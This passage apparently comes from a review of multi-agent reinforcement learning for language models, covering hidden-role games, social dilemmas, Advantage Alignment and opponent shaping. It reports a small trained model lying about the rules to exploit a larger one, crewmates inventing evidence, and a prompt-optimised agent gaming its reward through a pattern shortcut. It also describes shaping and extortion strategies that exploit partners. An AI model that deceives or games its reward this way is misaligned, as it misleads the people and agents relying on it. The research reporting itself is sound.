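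This is ordinary overfitting, and a developer who watched only the training games would have seen steady progress. He and colleagues recommend testing on other games to decide when to stop training, and they acknowledge that these should differ from the games used for the final results.

### When winning is a poor teacher

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about rewards based on winning. They trained a model in one seat in each of six games, with frozen models in the other seats. The learner's role varied from game to game, and its reward was 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

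The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the win rate reached 88% but ended at 38%. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended close to where it began. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from about 23% to 39%. Secret Hitler had the highest final win rate, 63%, but its average over all of training was 61%, so it improved little late in training.

Their explanation is credit assignment. A villager may correctly vote for a werewolf and still lose because three others didn't, and the update then discourages the correct vote. A result from Avalon supports this explanation particularly well. In that game, good players can complete their missions and still lose if the Assassin, an evil player, correctly names Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only as the Assassin, win-or-lose rewards worked because so much of the outcome depended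 on that one guess. The model learned to say very little during the missions and focus on the guess at the end. Three other roles, each trained in the same way, did not improve as steadily.

They then rewarded the parts of the game separately, beginning with reading other players. The model read the record of an unfinished game, named the hidden players, and was rewarded for accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The gain was larger when the model had more discussion to read. On a scale that penalises both missed werewolves and false accusations, its score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on records with one day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 on records with three. It had evidently learned to use evidence as it accumulated, but the games were only records, so no player could react to its guesses.

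Influence over votes was harder to teach. In one Avalon task, the other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the learner, and voted again. The learner earned a reward for moving the result in the intended direction, and its success rose by 11% to 21% in the five models tested. In One Night Werewolf, the learner played an accomplice trying to direct votes away from the werewolf and onto a target of its choice. Gains there ranged from 2% to 29%.

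Influence without accurate reading can be worse than nothing. In a test with no training, Zhang and colleagues prompted models on the good side in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to sway the others, or to do both. These are the win rates for two of the five models:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 21% |
| Beliefs only | 32% | 30% |
| Influence only | 33% | 12% |
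| Both | 37% | 34% |

Qwen3-4B did much worse when it planned only how to persuade, presumably because it persuaded the village to act on mistaken suspicions. When it also had to state its beliefs, it won more often than with either prompt alone.

### Training a whole side on both skills

Zhang and colleagues next combined the rewards for reading and influence and let one model play every member of a side. The members shared weights and learned from the same games, but each saw only its own private information. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player game, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The nine-player villagers also won between 72% and 96% of their games against werewolves controlled by nine different models, with 100 games played against each.

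These are by far the largest gains in any of the hidden-role studies, but it is harder to say what produced them. Zhang and colleagues stress that they did not reward winning, but they did reward events such as exiling a werewolf, and the villagers win by getting rid of the werewolves. They also changed two things at once, training a whole side instead of one player and replacing the win-or-lose reward with a detailed one. They mention that rewarding wins was unstable in preliminary runs of this kind, but give no results. Whole-team training with a plain win-or-lose reward did work for He and colleagues, at least on the games they trained on.

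Raters also compared complete nine-player games by the trained and untrained models, without knowing which was which. They could see every player's role and the good side's private reasoning, and scored each game from 1 to 5. There were 89 ratings for each model:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
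| Sound strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model got the higher overall score in 42 and the lower in 7. The difference in human-like play could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067), and the trained agents still made repetitive accusations and abruptly changed whom they suspected. Every average score was still below the middle of the scale. It is also unclear whether people gave all the ratings. Zhang and colleagues say invited participants did, but they repeat the analysis without one opponent model because it overlapped with the "evaluator", which suggests that a language model did some of the scoring.

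### Rewarding a message for what its listeners learn

An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), rewarded speaking and listening separately in a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms, and each player sees only what happens in the room they are in. The crewmates have tasks to finish, and the imposter tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

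Between messages, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability that it gives to the real imposter. Training uses this number in two ways. To improve listening, it applies the same loss as pre-training, −log *p*, with the true imposter as the correct answer. To improve speaking, it rewards each message by the change in the crewmates' total belief:

$$r = \sum_k p_k^{\text{after}} - \sum_k p_k^{\text{before}}$$

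Suppose Green is the imposter, and three living crewmates put the probability of this at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9. One of them says it saw Green leaving the room where the body was. The probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 1.5, so the message earns the increase of 0.6. A message that shifted suspicion to an innocent player would earn a negative reward even if the crew went on to win.

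With both listening training and a speaking reward, a small model with 1.5 billion weights won about twice as often as with RL on game results and tasks alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening training. Once the crewmates had learned to listen, they already shared their suspicions usefully, so the speaking reward added relatively little. That reward depended on whether listeners came to believe the right answer, regardless of what the message said, and crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter.

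### Why the studies disagree

He and colleagues found that a reward for winning was enough to teach these games, while Zhang and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues found that it was not. The starting model may explain the difference. When He and colleagues began RL, their model already gave 63% of its votes to hidden players in the training games, so rewarding wins could reinforce many good votes. Zhang and colleagues describe no imitation stage before their win-or-lose runs. But a good starting model isn't sufficient, because Sarkar and colleagues also tried starting from one that had learned to spot the imposter, and under ordinary RL it soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability.

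The matched repeats may matter more. If an algorithm compares results from different roles with one overall average, it favours whichever role wins more often. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in SPIRAL by using a separate baseline for each role. He and colleagues compared only games with identical deals, which removes the effect of role as well as the luck of the seating. Zhang and colleagues say that their groups shared "the same or comparable game condition", so it's unclear how closely the games matched. Sarkar and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare repeats of the same deal. The Assassin's success seems to fit this explanation because its role was fixed, but the three that didn't improve also had fixed roles.

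The games and the measurements also differed. He et al. trained on three games together and tested on hundreds of fixed deals. They never trained on Avalon or Spyfall, two of the games where Zhang et al. saw weak results. Zhang et al. judged progress by the rewards during training. Several of their figures, such as 0.88, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.38, are close to multiples of one-eighth, so each point on their curves may average only about eight games. With eight games and even odds, the typical chance error is 18 percentage points, which could hide a slow improvement or make performance appear to collapse.

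Ye and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained two versions of the same SFT model, which had 14 billion weights. For one, they labeled moves individually. A Witch who poisoned a werewolf got a good label, for example, and a speaker whom the others then voted out generally got a bad one. For the other, they labeled every move in a winning game good and every move in a losing game bad. The version trained on individual labels averaged 54.5% against a set of opponents and the version trained on game results averaged 45.8%, compared with 49.6% for imitation alone.

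Training on win-or-lose labels therefore made a well-prepared model worse. This doesn't contradict the GRPO result, because the training used a fixed collection of past games and didn't compare repeats of the same deal. Nobody has run the controlled test needed to find the cause, which would use one model and one set of games and switch the imitation stage and the matched repeats on and off separately.

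### What frozen partners leave out

MAPoRL argued for co-training because a lone learner may stop collaborating if its fixed partner collaborates too rarely. But He and colleagues' learner did learn to collaborate with teammates that never changed. The frozen teammates in Werewolves had been through SFT, could follow an argument, and already voted sensibly more often than not, so a learner that made a good case would probably get some support. A partner like that seems to be enough for a learner to learn to collaborate, whether or not the partner is learning too.

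Training all the teammates together can make things worse. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing. Only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted for whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew the rule or if a single crewmate was unaware of it. The researchers fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate, so that the others always had to play with a teammate that hadn't learned the rule.

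Freezing partners also has practical advantages. According to Zhang's survey of training for agent teams, freezing the sub-agents takes the least compute and is the most common arrangement, while joint training needs extra measures to keep it stable. *SAT* (Xie, 2026) proposes a compromise in which agents take turns updating, so each learns while the others stay fixed. Three models trained this way, each with 4 billion weights, beat Qwen3-32B by an average of 3.9% on two sets of competition mathematics problems. This suggests that teammates can all learn without doing so at the same time, though no agent solving mathematics problems has to work out which side the others are on.

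Variety among the partners may matter more than whether they learn. Ye and colleagues trained one model on games against a mixed pool of players and another on the same amount of data from games against copies of itself. The model trained with the mixed pool averaged 53.4%, while the one trained against its copies averaged 48.3%, slightly below imitation alone. No player's weights changed during the games, so the advantage came from meeting different players.

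There is a stronger case for training against opponents that learn than with teammates that learn. The hidden players in He and colleagues' study trained only against a frozen Gemma, and their improvement disappeared against another model. Sarkar and colleagues instead alternated between training imposters to mislead the current crewmates and training crewmates against the new imposters. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, and training the imposters further did little to lower it.

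## Whether agents trained for their own reward learn to cooperate

Unlike hidden-role games, where players win or lose as a side, social dilemmas reward each agent separately, and cooperation lasts only if it increases that reward. Small networks trained for their own reward have mostly ended up defecting. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 1996, and later researchers found the same with newer algorithms. Those networks started with no prior knowledge, whereas a language model starts with habits of fairness from human writing and from its training as an assistant. Piche and colleagues tested whether those habits persist after RL.

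The experiments used three games of ten rounds each. The first was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the model couldn't just recall what it had read about the game. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points, both agents can see all the values, and at least one kind of item is always worth more to one agent than to the other. The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information.

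### A round of Trust-and-Split

In each round, two players divide ten coins. A program deals them different hands from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand gets 10 points per coin and the other gets 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends one message. Both then propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise the program scales both down in proportion. It then shows both players the hands and the proposals, which exposes any lie.

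Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors, and both say so truthfully. If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob for none, Alice gets 100 points and Bob gets 0. If both ask for ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. Bob's restraint makes sense only because he will have the winning hand in about half the rounds. These are the average points per round, with the agent's own first:

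| | Partner yields with a losing hand | Partner always asks for ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields with a losing hand** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent always asks for ten** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Each round, an agent that acts greedily gains 2.5 points and lowers its partner's score by 25, whatever the partner does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which acting greedily is defecting.

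### Every model family became greedy

Piche and colleagues first used naive multi-agent RL, training models with GRPO as they played against themselves. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and all of them ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above that payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while and then collapsed to the greedy payoff, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins.

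The models probably learned to grab coins because they seldom retaliated against each other. If a partner yields its coins regardless of what happened earlier, an agent scores more in games where it grabs more, so the training update makes grabbing more likely. Grabbing lowers only the partner's score, which the agent's update doesn't include. Once both players grab, neither can raise its own score by yielding alone.

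Retaliation would make it unprofitable to grab coins with a losing hand. The grab gains an agent 5 points, but if its partner responds by asking for all ten coins in the next round, the agent loses 25 points on average. An agent can learn this only from partners that retaliate, and the partners did not learn to do so in training.

### A small model that misled larger ones

Piche and colleagues tested what a self-interested learner does to a partner that isn't learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times its size, set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept widening.

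It sometimes lied about the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it. The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, though it took about 150 steps and they ran it only once.

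A model that reasoned for longer would probably notice that scissors don't beat rock, so these results may be due more to low reasoning effort than to the use of large models. But more reasoning doesn't make a model a good bargainer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights by rewarding it for its own economic gain in two-party negotiations. The trained model earned more than twice the reward of much more general models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The test only compared how well the models bargained, so it doesn't show that the trained model could fool GPT-5.4 with a trick like the one about scissors.

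### Why rewarding the group's total is no cure

One remedy is to reward both agents with the sum of their points. This worked well when both agents were trained this way. In Trust-and-Split, two such agents averaged 49.9 points each out of a possible 50. But when one of them was paired with an agent from the naive runs, it earned 17.5 points and the naive agent earned 50.6.

An agent that yielded with every losing hand would have earned 25 against a greedy partner. These agents did worse, so they must also have asked for fewer than ten coins in some rounds when they held the winning hand. Their training rewarded the group's total, which falls when an agent asks for coins that are worth more to its partner, so it discouraged them from retaliating.

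The remedy might suit a developer who controls every agent, but a stranger's agent may have learned from a different reward.

### How Advantage Alignment works

What the agents lacked was reciprocity, and opponent shaping is a way to train it. LOLA, the first such method, imagines how the partner's next update would respond to the agent's behaviour. Its cost grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. They kept the ordinary policy update and changed only the advantage that goes into it:

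$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The first term, *A*<sup>1</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, is the agent's own advantage at turn *t*, as in naive RL. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing with this partner. It combines the agent's advantages from earlier turns, and the discount γ gives recent turns more weight. The partner's advantage at the current turn, *A*<sup>2</sup><sub>*t*</sub>, shows whether that turn is going well for the partner. The weight β scales the added term, and when β is zero the method reduces to naive RL.

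Suppose γ is 0.9 and β is 1. The agent's advantages in the last two turns were −1 and then −0.5, so the partner has been treating it badly. The agent now takes an action that gives the partner an advantage of 1. The sum is 0.81 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.26, and multiplying by βγ and by the partner's advantage gives an added term of about −1.13. Even if the action had an advantage of 0.5 for the agent itself, the total would be −0.63, and the update would make the action less likely. With past advantages of 1 and 0.5, the added term would be +1.13 and the update would encourage the same action. There are four cases:

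| The agent's recent results | Current turn is good for the partner | Current turn is bad for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Encourage the action | Discourage it |
| Bad | Discourage the action | Encourage it |

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions more often when it expects higher returns from them. The agent can then make the partner more likely to choose actions that benefit the agent by raising the returns that the partner later gets from them. The agent's own past advantages show which of the partner's actions were worth encouraging, because those advantages depended partly on what the partner did at the time.

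Small networks trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, so it won't disturb a stable cooperative pair. But two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the term won't move them away from defecting.

### Reciprocity in a language model

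Piche and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B, which played half its games against itself and half against stored earlier versions. Calculating the added term during training requires both agents' rewards, but the trained agent gets only the information an ordinary player would.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with a partner that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they lost little beyond the first round. These are the average points per round in the other two games, over eight training runs:

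| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

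(The cooperators and greedy agents are fixed programs in Split No-Comm and trained models in Trust-and-Split. The 127.5 follows from the game's rules.)

Greedy partners gained very little from the Advantage Alignment agents. In one game, Bob made a greedy proposal and Alice became greedy in response. She went back to cooperating two rounds later, after Bob had. An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the splitting games, where the model has to work out what counts as cooperating.

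The agents cooperated less with partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they scored 134.0 points against an unconditional cooperator, which scored 102.7. The method had taught them to cooperate when doing so raised their own score, not to value their partner's score. ShapeLLM, another method for language models, has shown that opponent shaping can also be used for exploitation.

### Which parts mattered, and what went wrong

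Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and let the resulting agents play each other, with three runs of each version:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same random start | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

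Every run became greedy without the added term, so earlier opponents and comparisons of matched games don't produce reciprocity by themselves. Earlier opponents were essential in Split No-Comm but made no visible difference in Trust-and-Split. Comparing matched games mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the scores much noisier. It couldn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random start to match.

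Training was unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to full cooperation. Two runs also stayed greedy in Split No-Comm, and one failed in the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those the training program calculated for the same text. The resulting faulty updates made the model's language drift until it often broke the required format.

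They also tried the Qwen settings on a model from another family, Olmo3 7B. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the model produced malformed output. Settings chosen for Olmo3 might have prevented this, but so far all the evidence that Advantage Alignment works on language models comes from one family.

Agents become greedy if the weight β is too small, but if it is too large, an agent can raise the added term by doing badly itself, since its own negative past advantages multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner give a positive number. All three games have only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding one term for each other agent, but it is harder to punish one greedy member of a group without hurting the rest.

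### A selfish learner with a partner that retaliates

In the most informative experiment, Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them with naive RL. Agents trained with naive RL had previously learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B, but the new agents learned to cooperate.

So naive RL doesn't always produce greedy agents, because cooperation is the best response to a partner that retaliates. This suggests that developers could train cooperative agents more cheaply by training one reciprocating agent with Advantage Alignment and using it as a frozen practice partner for the others. But an agent trained that way might learn only that cooperation earns more reward with this partner, and could still exploit a more trusting one. The frozen agents exploited unconditional cooperators in roughly this way.

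### What ordinary post-training does to cooperation

Most models never train on social dilemmas, but their post-training changes how they play them, including how they respond to the memory of past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 20.6% when it could see 80.

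A tit-for-tat player responds only to the previous round, but a model with a long record in its prompt still has earlier defections in view. When Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length that was full of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. The content of the record, rather than its length, had therefore caused much of the drop in cooperation.

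They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from one game, where the reasoning considered long-term gains. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games. They chose the examples for the reasoning, regardless of the final action, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Its partners were copies of itself. A model that cooperates with its copies nearly all the time could be as easy to exploit as the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the group's total.

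Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, looked for the stage of training at which the problem arises. They took seven families of open models and tested three versions of each: the pre-trained base model, the model after SFT, and a later version trained on preferences or by RL. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round each time and showed either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. These are the approximate rates of cooperation in five of the games with 40 rounds visible:

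| Game | Base | After SFT | After preference training or RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a cost to benefit the two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Contribute to a pool that everyone shares | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Hold back from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Averaged over these five games and a sixth about trust, showing the models 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by 1.2 points for the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 for the final versions. The drop grew mostly during SFT, before any RL. The exception was InternLM2, whose base model lost more cooperation than its later versions did.

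The base version of SmolLM2 cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games in the table, whatever the costs and benefits. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players do best if both claim a high amount, it claimed almost the lowest amount allowed. A model that kept picking the option in the same position on a list could produce that pattern, so these results don't show that base models are good cooperators. Some of the drop in cooperation after SFT may come from models starting to respond to the game.

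The effect of RL depended on the model. After GRPO training on mathematics alone, with no other agent involved, DeepSeekMath's contributions to the shared pool fell from about 36% to 4%. Liu, Du and colleagues followed another model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. RL for following instructions raised its cooperation from 38.6% to 53.1% across the five games with 40 rounds visible, and RL on mathematics then left it almost unchanged at 54.2%.

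They also tested whether the models cooperate because they expect to meet again. They showed models the same past rounds and said either that this was the last round or that another would almost certainly follow. A self-interested player should contribute nothing to the shared pool in the last round, since nobody can reward it afterwards. The models contributed 73.7% of the time in the last round and 73.2% when another was almost certain. In the shared-resource game, though, restraint rose from 43.9% to 59.0% when more rounds were likely. The models seem to react to how others have behaved more than they calculate the future benefits of cooperating, which may be why one bad stretch does such lasting harm to cooperation.

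### Paying a cost to help another agent

In many workplaces the dilemma is less symmetrical because one agent does the checking and another gets the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard in teams. When work is demanding and hard to observe, a worker who receives only a share of the result may do too little of it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this idea into a game for two agents.

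Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must give up a local task worth 0.35 and take a penalty of 0.10. It can then post a warning. The episode scores 0.55 if both agents check, warn and choose safely, and 0.35 if both do their local tasks instead.

GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22.2% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 0% for Claude Fable 5. Most of the smaller open models also scored near zero, because some rarely checked, some checked but didn't pass the warning on, and some couldn't keep to the format.

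Malenfant then isolated the incentive by using a scripted partner, which guaranteed that the team would succeed if the agent checked. The agent received a fraction α of the team's total reward of 1. Checking therefore benefited the agent only if α was greater than 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 when the fee was 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost exactly, never checking when α was just below it and always checking when α was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same.

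Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 calculated the payoffs equally well but often did not act on them. When checking would reduce their own reward, Opus still checked 46.3% of the time and Fable 97.9%, and their written reasoning sometimes put the other agent's safety ahead of the loss. Helping always benefited the team, so the models that followed their own reward most closely cooperated less whenever their share was small. Fable was much less generous in the full game, where it checked only 26.7% of the time.

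Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could teach some models to check, warn and choose. Training on scripted examples of these steps raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to check 74.5% of the time, up from 0.4%, but it hardly ever passed on what it found, and its teams still failed. SFT did not help Qwen3.6-27B. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed SmolLM3-3B's performance, but it rewarded well-formed reasoning and the prescribed action, so it didn't test whether models learn to cooperate out of self-interest.

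Malenfant used GEPA, the prompt-search method AgentGrad was compared with, to improve Muse Spark's instructions, rewarding the overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents did not achieve this by helping each other, and checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training episodes, the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value, and the new prompts instructed each agent to take the second-highest. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

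A second method, CREDIT, prevented this shortcut. It showed the agents sets of episodes that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and gave credit for checking only if checking improved the result in every episode in the set. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 then checked, warned and succeeded every time, under all three patterns. They also kept checking when it was no longer useful. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, Opus still paid the fee to check, though it would have done at least as well in every episode without checking.

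## Whether agents can learn to anticipate partners who are learning

Piche and colleagues' greedy agents each learned as if the other would stay the same. An agent that could foresee how its behaviour would affect its partner's next update might have found it worthwhile to retaliate or to cooperate first. Foerster, Chen and colleagues built this foresight into LOLA's training rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

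### Looking one update ahead

A naive learner changes its weights θ¹ to raise its return *V*¹ against the partner's current weights θ². A LOLA agent instead raises the return it would get after the partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a second term to the update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 \propto \nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

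The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies how much the agent gains when the partner's weights change by how much the agent's weights alter the direction the partner will learn in.

Suppose a weight *x* sets how reliably an agent returns cooperation, and a weight *y* sets how often its partner cooperates. The agent's return is 2*y* − 0.5*x*. Raising *x* directly lowers this return at a rate of 0.5, so a naive learner reduces *x*. The partner's return is (3*x* − 1)*y*, so cooperating benefits the partner only if *x* is above 1/3. LOLA adds a term for how *x* affects the agent's return through the partner's next update. This term is η × 2 × 3, which is 0.6 if the partner's learning rate η is 0.1. The total is then +0.1, so the agent becomes more reciprocal.

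Foerster and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers hadn't programmed that strategy in and were surprised to see it, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent scored higher (−1.28 to −1.54).

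The second term makes LOLA impractical for large models because it involves a derivative for every pair of weights, one from each agent. Foerster and colleagues' simplest policies had five weights each, which makes 25 pairs, but two models with 2 billion weights each would have 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A program can avoid writing out all these derivatives, but estimates of them from sampled games are very noisy, and the agent still needs access to its partner's weights and learning rule.

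Foerster and colleagues tried estimating a partner's weights from its moves. In their Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Agents that knew each other's weights took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that estimated the weights did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from ignoring colour, even though the networks were small.

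LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other without adjusting to the other's attempts to do the same.

### Watching a partner learn

An agent doesn't need those derivatives if it can play for long enough to see its partner change. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, played simple games in which each move was a single token. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five episodes, so it played through several of its partner's updates before its own.

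The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a running count of every outcome in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carried over from one episode to the next, and the shaper was trained to maximise its total score over the trial. A move that lost points in the first episode could therefore raise that total if it changed what the partner did in the fourth. The shaper was trained with ordinary PPO and had no access to its partner's weights.

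Garcia Segura and colleagues tried five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, going straight beats swerving, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and hunting hare is safe but pays less. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. These are the average scores per round after training:

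| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper took nearly everything. In the last two, where mutual cooperation was best for the shaper, it led its partner to cooperate and both gained.

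The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is the most striking case, because the partner could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to zero. By then the partner probably defected so rarely that its updates contained little evidence that defecting would earn more points.

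Extra information alone did not produce this. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner the outcome counts for the current episode, both players still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. But those counts reset after each episode, so the test doesn't separate the effect of longer memory from the effect of training on the whole trial. Shapers did equally well against partners that began by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each one. That means we can't tell whether a single shaper could do well against a partner it hadn't trained with.

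They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both scores. With that reward, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on the group's total score.

ShapeLLM depends on a partner that updates its weights between episodes, but most deployed models don't update their weights between conversations. They do adjust to what they read in the prompt, and another agent can influence that faster kind of learning too.

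### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma that exploit a partner's willingness to adapt. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) explain in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that a player using an extortionate strategy ensures that its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain, whatever the partner does.

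Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. An extorter always defects after its partner has defected, and cooperates five times in seven after its partner has cooperated. If the partner always defects, both players earn 0. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 3/7 of a point a round (0.43), while the extorter earns 9/7 (1.29). The split is unfair, but the partner can't do better than always cooperating.

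People also accept unequal splits. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people eventually cooperated with an extortionate program about as often as with a generous one. The extortionate program scored higher than the generous one when the game was long and the players knew they faced a computer.

When two extorters play each other, each returns only five-sevenths of the cooperation it receives, so cooperation declines until both end up with nothing. If both are also learning, they may escape this outcome.

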